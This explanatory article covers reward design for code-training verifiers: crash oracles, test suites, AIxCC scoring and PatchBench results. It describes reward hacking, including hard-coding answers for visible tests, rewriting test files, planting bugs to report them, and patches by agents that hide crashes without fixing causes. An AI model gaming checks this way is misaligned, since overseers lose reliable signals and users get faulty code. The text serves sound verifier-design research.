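# How crash oracles and unit tests are gamed as training rewards

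## What a crash and a passed test suite each show

In reinforcement learning, a language model makes several attempts at a task, a scorer gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In the version that companies first used for chatbots, the scorer was a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that network with an ordinary program, called the verifier, that checks each output and decides the reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the DeepSeek-R1 model, and report that most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR.

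The usual arithmetic is short. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, the verifier gives each response a reward r of 0 or 1, and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares response i with its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If two of eight programs pass the check, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets a score of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes the two passing programs more likely and the six failing ones less likely. The formula doesn't depend on whether a passing program is correct, so, as Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

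Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how easily the result can be verified, and cites coding problems with good test cases as an example. But even when the verifier is a program, a model can reward hack, which means earning reward by meeting the verifier's check without doing the intended task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) ran search and simple learning procedures against programs used as verifiers for mathematics, structured tool calls and code, each with realistic bugs. In these small controlled settings, the procedures found outputs with high reward and low correctness. Earlier confidence in programs, which looked safer than learned scorers, was therefore too high. One earlier survey that Gupta and Joshi discuss had presented reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as practically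 free of reward hacking, since a model cannot trick a compiler.

Crash oracles and test suites are quite different verifiers. A crash oracle runs a program on an input that the model submits, and rewards the model if the program crashes. Trainers use it to teach models to find or reproduce bugs, as in the security training that *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes. A test suite runs the model's code on prepared inputs, and rewards the model if every result matches the expected one. For program repair, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using this kind of execution as the primary reward whenever patches can be tested.

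A crash oracle can miss many memory errors in C and C++ because they do not stop the program. For example, a read from memory that the program has already released may return stale data. Developers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds code that halts the program and reports the error when it happens. According to its manual, *AddressSanitizer*, a sanitizer from the widely used LLVM compiler project, catches errors including reads and writes outside a block of memory, uses of memory after its release, and double releases, but makes the program run about half as fast. The manual's example program reserves space for 100 integers, releases it, and then reads one of them. The report gives the type of error, the line that made the bad read, and the lines that released and reserved the memory.

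A crash oracle also needs a definition of a crash. The server in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) copies each submitted input into a fresh container, an isolated copy of the system, and passes it to a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to the library under test. The server counts a sanitizer report, a segmentation fault (the operating system stops a program for accessing memory it isn't allowed to access) or an abort (the program stops itself) as a crash. It does not count a run that only times out, gets killed or leaks memory.

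### An existence claim and a universal claim

Let D be the set of permitted inputs, those that a program P has to handle, and let S(x, P(x)) mean that P behaves on input x as its specification requires. A bug finder wants to establish an existence claim:

∃x ∈ D: not S(x, P(x)), or in words, some permitted input x makes P misbehave.

A programmer wants to establish a universal claim:

∀x ∈ D: S(x, P(x)), or in words, for every permitted x, P meets its specification.

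The two claims are negations of each other, so a single bad run proves the existence claim and refutes the universal one. Good runs settle neither claim until they cover all of D. The crash oracle runs the x that the model submitted and rewards the model if the run is bad. The test suite runs a finite sample T of the inputs and rewards the model if none of the runs is bad.

| Verifier and claim | Reward paid | Reward withheld |
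|---|---|---|
| Crash oracle: some permitted input makes P misbehave | The input crashes P. Strong evidence, since the input is the very example the claim needs. | The input does not crash P. Weak evidence, since another input may. |
| Test suite: P meets its specification on every permitted input | Every test passes. Weak evidence, since P may fail outside T. | A test fails. Strong evidence if the test is sound, since one counterexample refutes the claim. |

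A crash oracle thus pays on its strong verdict and a test suite pays on its weak one.

Crash oracles and test suites can both err in two directions. A false positive is a reward given although the claim the designer cares about is false, and a false negative is a reward withheld although that claim is true. An oracle that ignores timeouts produces a false negative when an input exposes a real flaw by making a server hang forever. Test suites produce false negatives when a test is unsound, meaning that it requires something a correct program need not do. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, specified a function that returns the element before x in a list. While checking the essay, Wayne discovered that the specification was false for the list [a, r, x, r], so a program that correctly returned r would have violated it.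 Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected even the reference fix, the accepted correct patch for the task.

### Dijkstra's remark and incorrectness logic

The weakness of a passed test was known long before language models. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Dijkstra's argument used a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but it had to be right on all of them because nobody knew in advance which ones users would need.

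Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) adds that random sampling doesn't solve the problem. It covers a negligible fraction of the cases and can miss whole classes of critical ones, so it reveals only the most obvious blunders. Dijkstra also complained that everyone accepts that one counterexample disproves a mathematical conjecture, but when a program fails, its author will plead that the failure was only a very special case.

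Wayne lists three exceptions to the remark. If a function has few enough inputs, a tester can try them all. Tests also show whether the function is correct on the inputs they run, which are sometimes the only ones users care about. Finally, a tester can divide the inputs into classes, prove that a function that is correct for one member of a class is correct for the rest, and then test one member of each class.

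Much practical testing relies on an informal version of that division into classes, which is unreliable when test results are used as a training reward. The proof depends on the structure of the code. (Dijkstra's own remedy was to study a program's structure until one could argue that if certain cases work, the others must work too.) A test suite written before the code exists can't rely on such an argument. Its author may expect 7 and 8 to go through the same branch, but the program a model later writes may treat them differently. To show that the untested cases work, someone has to reason about the finished code, as in a formal proof.

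Bug finding has acquired a logic of its own as well. Peter O'Hearn published incorrectness logic in 2020 as a counterpart to Tony Hoare's logic of 1969 for proving programs correct, and Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, set the two side by side. Take a set A of starting states, and let R be the set of all states that the program can reach from them. Both logics describe R by some other set Q, and they differ in the direction of the inclusion:

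Hoare: {A} P {Q} holds when R ⊆ Q.

O'Hearn: [A] P [Q] holds when Q ⊆ R.

Hoare's Q is an over-approximation. It includes every state the program can reach, so if Q contains no error, the program has none, but Q may also contain errors that never occur. O'Hearn's Q is an under-approximation. It includes only states the program can reach from some starting state in A, so any error in Q is real, but Q may omit other errors. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness*, by Möller, O'Hearn and Hoare, explains that over-approximation can raise false alarms but misses no bugs, while under-approximation can miss bugs but raises no false alarms. The paper places testing among the under-approximate methods.

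A crash fits this scheme. A contains the submitted input, Q contains the error it led to, and the inclusion holds because the run took place. Bruni and Gori also give the principle of denial, which carries the result over to Hoare logic, where one reachable state outside Hoare's Q refutes Hoare's claim. A passed test suite is also an under-approximation, a record of good states that the program reached from the inputs in T. The problem is that training rewards a pass as if this record were an over-approximation covering all of D.

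Möller and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a false claim of a bug, so a faulty program that passes its tests is a false negative in their terms. A reward designer would call the same event a false positive, because the verifier has rewarded a wrong program.

### Three bad values in 65,536

Suppose a file format has a 16-bit field, which can hold 65,536 values, and a parser mishandles exactly three of them. A model that crashes the parser by submitting a file with one of those three values has proved that the bug exists, regardless of how the parser handles the other 65,535.

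Now suppose that the same faulty parser comes before a test suite of 100 values drawn at random. Each draw misses the bad values with probability 1 − 3/65,536, so the parser passes all 100 tests with probability

(1 − 3/65,536)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.995.

The suite accepts the faulty program about 99.5% of the time. A tester would need about 65,400 random draws for a 95% chance of catching it, which is nearly as many tests as trying every value once. Testing every value is feasible for a single 16-bit field, and it would prove the program correct if the expected answer for each value were correct. Two interacting 16-bit fields have about 4.3 billion combinations, and a real file has many more than two fields.

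*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug much like this one, which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a video library. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which block of the picture. Each entry is 16 bits long, and the value 65,535 means "no slice yet". Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536, so that one slice's number equals the marker. The decoder then mistakes a nonexistent neighbouring block for part of that slice and writes outside its memory. A 2010 rewrite of the code made the flaw exploitable. According to figures from Anthropic that VentureBeat reports, fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes, had run the faulty code path 5 million times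 without triggering the bug. They had evidently never run it with the slice number that does.

The 99.5% figure in the parser example assumes that the faulty program was written without regard to the tests and passes by luck. A model that can read the 100 test values can instead write a program that passes every time, by looking up the expected answers for those values and returning nonsense for the other 65,436. Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's error systematic when it depends on a property of the output, such as a format or a keyword, and random when it does not. The distinction matters because a model can learn to trigger a systematic error. The choice of inputs offers no such shortcut with a crash oracle, because the model chooses them itself and its task is to read the parser's code until it finds a bad value.

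### Where each reward is open to gaming

A run can crash without giving the designer what they wanted.

A crash may come from an input that isn't permitted. LLVM's documentation for its fuzzer, libFuzzer, requires a harness to tolerate any input, including empty, huge and malformed ones. Under that rule, D contains every possible string of bytes. But a carelessly written harness may call the library in a way that the library's documentation forbids, causing a real crash even though the library has no bug.

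Some programs abort on purpose when they meet data they cannot handle, so not every crash comes from a flaw, and an oracle that counts aborts will reward those crashes too. Sanitizer reports are much better evidence. LLVM's developers do not expect AddressSanitizer to produce false positives, apart from one optional kind of check on containers such as lists, which can misfire when only part of a program is compiled with the sanitizer. Carlini and colleagues call the tool a "perfect crash oracle" and report that Firefox's developers had confirmed all 112 bugs they received from an earlier Anthropic model. A sanitizer can establish that a memory error happened but not whether it matters, so their procedure ends with another run of the model to filter out bugs that are technically valid but too minor or obscure.

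A designer also needs to know that the crash happened in the real program, and often that the bug is new. To confirm that the crash is real, *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* runs each input in a fresh container and replays every saved input after the session. To check that the bug is new, it gives each crash a signature made up of the sanitizer, the crash type and the top three functions on the call stack, and counts only distinct signatures. Without such a rule, a model could be rewarded repeatedly for one easy bug. A designer who wants one particular bug also needs to tell crashes apart, because a large C or C++ project has dozens of reachable crashes, as *MiMo-V2.6* notes.

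All these are disputes about what x, P and "misbehave" mean. The inputs that the oracle never ran do not enter into them.

Untested inputs are the main weakness of a test suite used as a reward. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, define the reward as above, 1 if the program returns the expected output on every test and 0 otherwise. They sampled programs from two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on three programming benchmarks, ran each problem's public tests, and compared the results with whether the programs were actually correct. Every program that failed the tests was wrong, which follows from their assumption that the tests check only what a correct program must do. Between about 20% and 67% of the programs that passed were also wrong, depending on the benchmark and the model.

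The highest shares of wrong programs among those that passed come from a benchmark called TACO, although its tests were not especially lax. For the smaller model, the public tests caught 87.9% of the wrong programs, yet 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong. Together, these figures imply that only about 6 in every 100 sampled programs were correct. Of the other 94, the tests caught about 82 and let through 11 or 12, which is more than the number of correct programs. So even with equally strict tests, the harder the problem is for the model, the larger the share of the reward that goes to wrong programs. Public tests are a basic check, and a fuller suite would catch more. Xu and colleagues conclude that a pass means only that nothing has yet shown the program to be wrong, and their training method learns only from the rejections.

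An incorrect program can also pass when a test's assertions, the statements that define a correct result, are too weak. For example, a test of a sorting function might check only whether the output is in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list would pass this test on every input in D. Adding inputs does not help, because the test checks an easier requirement than S.

The two verifiers share some weaknesses that are unrelated to either claim. One is that the model may be able to alter the checker. Gupta and Joshi list access to the verifier or its environment among the four points where errors enter training. A model with such access might rewrite the test file or, under a crash oracle, add a bug to the target and then report it as a discovery. Running the check on a clean copy that the model cannot reach prevents this for both verifiers, but it does not prevent the model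 from copying answers. A model may reproduce a crashing input from a published bug report or find the reference fix in a project's later history. Carlini and colleagues turned to previously unknown bugs partly because results on known ones could not separate skill from memory. By the definitions above, the reward for a copied answer is not a false positive, because the bug exists or the patch is correct, but the model has not done the work that the reward was meant to teach.

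## Crashing inputs and patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge was a contest that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H. Teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. To prove a flaw, a system submitted an input that crashed the program. It also submitted a patch, a change to the source code meant to remove the flaw and preserve the program's intended behaviour. The organisers therefore had to judge both an existence claim, that some input crashes the program, and a universal claim, that the patched program behaves as intended on every input.

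Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final using the organisers' database and the source code of all seven finalist systems. The systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had made the 48 scored projects, which contained 63 planted vulnerabilities, from 24 real code bases in C and Java. Most of the vulnerabilities were handwritten imitations of historical bugs, so that a model could not just recall them from its training data. In 16 projects the systems had 12 hours to search all the code, and in the other 32 they had six hours to find flaws that one recent change had introduced or exposed.

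*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the report of the winning Team Atlanta, gives 26 June 2025 as the start of the scored round. The results came out in August. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* uses a slightly higher total of 70 known vulnerabilities, of which the systems together found 54 and patched 43.

The teams built these systems by hand, mostly around commercial language models, so the final shows which bad submissions the checks let through, but not what a model would learn if the same checks decided its reward. The teams did have good reason to study the scoring rules, because the top prize was $4 million, according to *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025), a post by the finalist Trail of Bits.

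### Checking an input

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that makes a crash possible through one of the supplied fuzz harnesses. Under that definition, showing that an input causes a crash is nearly the same as showing that a vulnerability exists. A system submitted its input and named a harness and a sanitizer, and the organisers ran the input themselves. The crash had to recur reliably and expose a problem in the project's code, not just in the harness. It did not have to come from a sanitizer. Kim and colleagues add that exceptions counted, as did timeouts where the organisers had configured them. If the task concerned a recent change, the input also had to run on the old version of the program without crashing it.

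The systems ran their own similar checks before submitting anything, and some of these checks missed real bugs. One flaw planted in systemd, a component of many Linux systems, causes a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but Zhang and colleagues found that systems that ran each input only once discarded valid discoveries. AddressSanitizer does not detect another flaw, an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d. Only the Trail of Bits system handled it successfully, using a different sanitizer.

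In a side task, the organisers asked the systems to judge 13 vulnerability reports, five of which were false. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits endorsed a report if it matched one of their crashing inputs and otherwise gave no answer, because failing to find a crash does not show that a report is false. Trail of Bits answered only once, correctly. Team Atlanta endorsed two of the false reports because it had matched them to real crashes with other causes. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on a language model's judgement, answered all 13, and got 10 right.

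### Checking a patch

A correct patch must ensure that no input triggers the flaw any longer and that every legitimate input still produces the right result. The organisers applied each patch to the original source code, rebuilt the program and ran functional tests, which could include both the project's public tests and new ones. After the deadline, they also replayed crashing inputs for the flaw, pooled from all the teams and the organisers. The crashing inputs check the first requirement and the functional tests check the second, but each covers only a sample of the possible inputs.

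People then reviewed the patches, because some of the tricks that DARPA banned can pass such checks. In DARPA's example, a program releases the same block of memory twice, and a patch could stop the crash by deleting every instruction that releases memory. The program would probably still produce the correct output in a short functional test, but it would use more and more memory as it ran. DARPA also banned patches that start a separate process to hide the faulty code from the sanitizer. A script can detect a patch that edits the harness or the test files by checking which files it changes, but someone usually has to read the code to decide whether a patch removes a flaw or only hides it. Kim and colleagues confirm that the patches were manually assessed for scoring.

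### Points and penalties

The score for a discovery or a repair fell steadily over the time allowed, to half its initial value at the deadline:

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

A valid crashing input earned 2τ points and a successful patch earned 6τ, so their ranges were 1–2 and 3–6 points. The patch was worth more because it solves the developers' problem, whereas a crashing input only demonstrates it. Systems could earn further points by judging reports and by correctly linking an input, a patch and a report that concerned the same flaw. The organisers then multiplied the total for each project by an accuracy multiplier:

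AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones. At 90% accuracy the penalty is negligible, and at 50% it is about 6%.

Suppose a system has 12 hours. After three hours it submits a valid crashing input, which earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. After six hours it submits four different patches for the flaw, and one of them works, which earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Two of its five submissions are accurate, so r = 0.4 and AM = 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87. The system keeps about 5.44 of its 6.25 points, a loss of 13%.

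That is a small penalty for three wrong patches. If all four had failed, r would have been 0.2 and the system would have kept 1.03 of its 1.75 points. Compared with submitting no patch, the four guesses gain about 3.7 points if one works and lose about 0.7 if none does. In this example, guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance that one of the patches works is above about 16%, although DARPA intended the multiplier to discourage brute force.

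DARPA did not penalize patches that applied and built but failed the functional tests, reasoning that developers normally revise a patch after seeing test results. This exemption is fair to honest competitors, but it also let a system keep submitting patches until one passed. A pass after repeated attempts is weaker evidence that the patch is correct.

Duplicate patches counted as inaccurate. Duplicate crashing inputs did not, and the organisers could use them to test patches. Submitting extra inputs for the same flaw earned no additional points and could lower a system's score, because the organisers scored only the last one, and later submissions were worth less. Team Lacrosse's system broke down early and produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single vulnerability. The accuracy figures count these as one submission, with a score of 100%.

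The penalty for inaccurate submissions changed the final ranking. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the penalty, but lost 16.3 points to it and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

### Wrong patches that passed

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues also ran two patching agents under laboratory conditions. These were Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, one of several patching agents in Team Atlanta's system. They then manually reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check.

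| Agent | Passed every automatic check | Wrong on review | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (37.7%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (45.6%) | 31 |

If the automatic checks had been used as a training reward, they would have rewarded every wrong patch in the table. The checks also ranked the agents incorrectly. MultiRetrieval had more patches that passed, but Claude Code had more that were correct, although the differences are small.

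Several of the study's authors belong to Team Atlanta, and others work for Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise the contest. Since MultiRetrieval is Team Atlanta's own agent, those authors have no obvious reason to exaggerate its errors. If reviewers missed subtle mistakes, the true shares of wrong patches would be higher.

Some of the wrong patches suppressed the crash without fixing its cause. For several infinite loops, for instance, the agents added a fixed limit on iterations instead of correcting the logic that kept the loop running. Other patches fixed only the path that the known crashing input took. Still others introduced a new bug, such as a memory leak, or relied on a misunderstanding of the data the program handles.

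The hardest errors for a test suite to catch may be those that change how the program handles ordinary inputs. One flaw planted in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files, let a malicious archive use symbolic links (files that point to other files) to reach files outside the extraction folder. A correct fix checks where each link leads and leaves the link unchanged. One patch instead converted relative links into absolute paths. This stopped the attack, and the functional tests did not cover the difference, but if a user later moved the extracted folder, its links would still point to the old location.

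*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) later compared patching agents using the automatic standard alone. It counted a patch as correct if it stopped the supplied input from crashing the program and passed the functional tests. By this measure, Claude Code repaired 16 of 19 Java flaws from the contest. Given the hand review by Zhang and colleagues, 16 looks more like an upper limit than a count of correct repairs, though their 37.7% cannot be applied directly because it comes from a different mix of flaws.

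### The finalists' error rates

Zhang and colleagues also give the accuracy of the seven finalists for both kinds of submission:

| Team | Crashing inputs counted | Accurate | Patches counted | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 100% | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 31 | 90.3% | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 55 | 61.8% | 63 | 31.7% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 35 | 80.0% | 60 | 23.3% |
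| Shellphish | 31 | 90.3% | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 45 | 91.1% | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 100% | 3 | 33.3% |

Six of the seven teams were less accurate with patches than with crashing inputs. Across all seven, 203 of 241 crashing inputs (84%) and 99 of 202 patches (49%) were accurate. Much of the gap comes from Theori and Fuzzing Brain, which submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two projects, probably because they generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Without those two teams, 93% of crashing inputs and 82% of patches were accurate.

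Shellphish's perfect score is based on 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute the score to strict filtering, including five minutes of fuzzing on each patched program, and to which flaws the team happened to patch. They do not conclude that Shellphish's system had solved the problem of wrong patches.

The two accuracy columns measure somewhat different things. An inaccurate crashing input did not reliably crash the program when the organisers ran it, so the crash oracle had already rejected it. Inputs that crashed only because of a fault in the harness would be false positives of the oracle, but DARPA's rules excluded them from the accuracy calculation. The 10% of Trail of Bits' crashing inputs that were inaccurate are therefore not comparable to the 38% of Claude Code's passing patches that were wrong, because those patches had passed every automatic check.

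In the patch column, a patch was inaccurate if it did not apply or build, failed to remove a flaw, or was surplus. Zhang and colleagues treat the shortfalls of Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, 16% and 21%, as rates of semantically wrong patches. The real rates could be lower, because surplus patches may account for some of the shortfall.

The links that systems drew between their submissions give a cleaner comparison, because a link could fail through either a faulty patch or a wrong pairing. The teams submitted 99 linked sets of inputs, patches and reports, and 91 were correct. Seven of the other eight failed because the patch did not work, and one failed because its items did not match.

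## One crashing input as proof of a bug and as a test of its fix

The contest's organisers replayed a pool of crashing inputs on every patch, and people then read the code. Many repair tools and benchmarks use a simpler check and rerun only x₀, the input that revealed the bug. Before the repair, x₀ crashes the original program P, which proves that P has a flaw. If x₀ no longer crashes the patched program P′, the benchmark counts the flaw as fixed for every input. It is treating x₀ as a test suite with a single test, which asserts only that the program doesn't crash. The patcher has had x₀ from the start and can rerun it after each edit. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, call this the "oracle-reuse problem", because a repair system uses the same evidence to build a patch and then to judge it.

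*SEC-bench* (2025), a benchmark of security tasks in C and C++ projects, judges patches by the single crashing input. When it appeared, the best agents patched 34.0% of its 200 vulnerabilities at most. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on a 300-task version, and it passed 97.3%. They doubted that the agent had repaired that many flaws. 81% of its patches edited a function on the crash stack, the chain of function calls in progress when the program crashed, which the sanitizer prints in its report. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the crash stack, yet 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks edited a function on the stack and passed. A fix in a different place from the developers' can be valid, so 64% is not an error rate, but it is a reason to inspect the patches.

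### A packing error in mruby

One SEC-bench task is CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. According to OSV's public record, *CVE-2022-1276* (2022), the flaw has a severity of 8.4 out of 10 and might let an attacker run arbitrary code.

In mruby, a compiler first translates a Ruby program into bytecode, and a virtual machine then executes the bytecode. The two share a convention for passing arguments to a function. The compiler puts up to 14 arguments in separate registers, but packs 15 or more into an array and puts the array in a single register. The virtual machine looks at the number of arguments to decide which of the two it will find. The crash happens as follows:

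1. A Ruby program assigns a value to a slice of a string, using 13 positional arguments and a keyword argument. The keyword argument and the assigned value take two more places, which makes 15.
2. The compiler should now pack the arguments. But the condition that triggers packing tests for 14 positional arguments when it should also accept 13, so the compiler leaves them all in separate registers.
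3. The virtual machine sees a count of 15 and treats the first register as a pointer to an array.
4. The register holds an ordinary value. The virtual machine uses it as an address and reads outside the permitted memory, and AddressSanitizer reports the error there.

The compiler finishes this work before the crash, so the function with the mistake does not appear on the crash stack. The developer corrected the packing condition because, according to the commit message on GitHub's *codegen.c* page, two extra arguments are still to come. The agent instead edited the virtual machine, adding a check that the first register holds an array.

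| Ruby code with 13 positional arguments and a keyword argument | Original program | Developer's fix | Agent's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns to a string slice; first argument is not an array (the supplied input) | Reads outside memory | Passes the arguments correctly | No crash, but the arguments are still unpacked |
| Assigns to an array slice | Reads outside memory | Passes the arguments correctly | Still reads outside memory |
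| Assigns to a string slice; first argument is an array | Silently uses the wrong arguments | Passes the arguments correctly | Silently uses the wrong arguments |

The second row crashes because the agent guarded only one of several routines that read arguments. In the third row the new check succeeds because the register holds an array. The virtual machine then treats the contents of that one argument as the whole argument list, and the method computes its answer from the wrong values. A second crashing input would expose the failure in the second row. The program in the third row doesn't crash, so a tester has to know the right answer to notice the fault.

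Agents sometimes trace a bug past the crash site to its cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes another mruby bug that begins in the compiler and crashes the virtual machine. The compiler replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after it had already set a jump's destination, so the jump landed in the middle of an instruction. Codex, with the older model GPT-5.2, wrote its own tool for reading the bytecode, noticed the one-byte shift and corrected the compiler. Kumushi, an agent that Wang and colleagues had built specifically to find root causes, only added an index check in the virtual machine. Both patches passed every automatic check in the study, so a reward based on those checks would have been the same for both.

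### How PatchBench chooses its bugs

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to make such differences visible. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, covering 16 types of weakness, and starts from real flaws in a public collection called ARVO. They kept only flaws that the developers had fixed in functions outside the crash stack. They also compared the set F_c of functions on the crash stack with the set F_p on the call stack when the run first reaches the place of the fix, and required

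|F_p ∩ F_c| / |F_p ∪ F_c| ≤ 1/2.

An agent therefore cannot find the place to edit from the sanitizer's report alone. This also makes the tasks harder than average. Fewer than a third of the SEC-bench tasks have fixes outside the crash stack, so PatchBench's failure rates probably overstate how often agents fail on ordinary crashes.

To stop agents from reciting an old fix, Shen and colleagues reintroduced each bug by reversing the developers' patch in the newest version of the project where that was possible. They then rewrote the surrounding code, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops, so the original patch would no longer apply.

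Finally, they prepared a reference fix for each task by hand, because the developers' commits were not always reliable. ARVO lists one commit in the graphics library Skia as the fix for a buffer overflow. The commit only changed the width of a data type, which altered how the fuzz harness interpreted its input. The old crashing input stopped crashing but the overflow remained, so ARVO's builders, relying on the single-input check, mistook a human's patch for a fix.

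The study tested 11 agents, including the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge running on newer models. Most had a budget of $5 per task. Raising the limit to $25 for three of them increased the share of tasks solved by at most 2.3 percentage points, so budget was not the main obstacle.

### More crashing inputs, then ordinary ones

PatchBench generates further inputs by running two fuzzers on the vulnerable program for ten minutes each. One follows the path of the original crashing input and then departs from it, and the other explores more widely. The first finds a median of 33 new ways to trigger the same flaw per task, compared with 4 for the second. Inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not the program with the reference fix form the crashing set. Inputs that cause no error in either program form the benign set.

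A patch passes the security check if no input in the crashing set causes a sanitizer error. To pass the check on normal behaviour, it must cause no sanitizer error on the benign set, produce the same output as the reference fix on that set, and pass every project test that the reference fix passes. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes both checks.

| Agent | Original input | All crashing inputs | Normal behaviour | Solved |
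|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

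On average, testing only the original input inflates the number of solved tasks by a factor of 1.83 (83.1/45.3). For Codex, 207 patches passed on the original input and 126 passed every check. A reward based on the original input would have gone to 81 patches that failed the fuller checks, 39% of those rewarded. It would also have favoured the wrong agent in some comparisons. For example, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, did far better on the original input with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks with GPT-5.

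The most common fault, found in 41 of Codex's 81 rejected patches, was a guard placed only near the crash. In the chemistry library RDKit, for instance, Codex enlarged one array just before it overflowed, but with other inputs, the same bad values reached different arrays. Testing a patch on extra crashing inputs exposes such a guard if the fuzzer happens to find another route to the underlying bug.

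A longer or cleverer search finds more ways to exploit a flaw. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested patches for 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects. Once a patch blocked the original exploit, a second agent attacked the patch. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacker found another exploit that worked. Some of these may be the original attack in a different encoding, since the system rejected only exact repeats, but each defeated a patch that a single-input check would have accepted. The patcher then had to block the new exploit too, and the exchange continued for up to four rounds. In four runs, the attacker still succeeded in the last round.

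Wang and colleagues ran a fuzzer for 12 hours per bug to test each patch on variations of the original input. Three security researchers then judged the patches that survived, without knowing which agent had written each one. They classed 34 of 153 patches from Codex and 23 of 152 from Kumushi as symptom fixes, which suppress the crash without repairing the underlying defect. All of these symptom fixes had passed the fuzzing. However, a symptom fix does not necessarily leave the program exploitable, and the reviewers disagreed in about one in six comparisons.

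A patcher can stop any number of inputs from crashing a program by removing the feature they exercise. Buttercup, Trail of Bits' system, stopped an overflow in the network library nDPI by deleting the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. The checks on normal behaviour are meant to catch such patches. The crashing inputs are still needed, because a patcher who changed nothing could often pass those checks.

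Of the three checks on normal behaviour, the output comparison had the lowest average pass rate, at 75.5%, compared with 79.9% for the project's tests and 95.7% for the check for new sanitizer errors. Without the output comparison, the average solved rate would have been 8.1 points higher. In the 3D-model library Assimp, a loop caused an overflow by skipping an invalid face without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the result.

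PatchBench compares outputs only on benign inputs. On a crashing input, it accepts any run without a sanitizer error, whether the program handles the input or rejects it. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the patched program handles the crashing input correctly. In its example, PHP's range function crashes when a script calls range(9.9, '0'). The call is legal and should return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. A generated patch checked the types at the crash site and stopped the script with an error. The patch passed the replay of the crash and PHP's existing tests, but failed the test that PHP's developers had added with their own fix.

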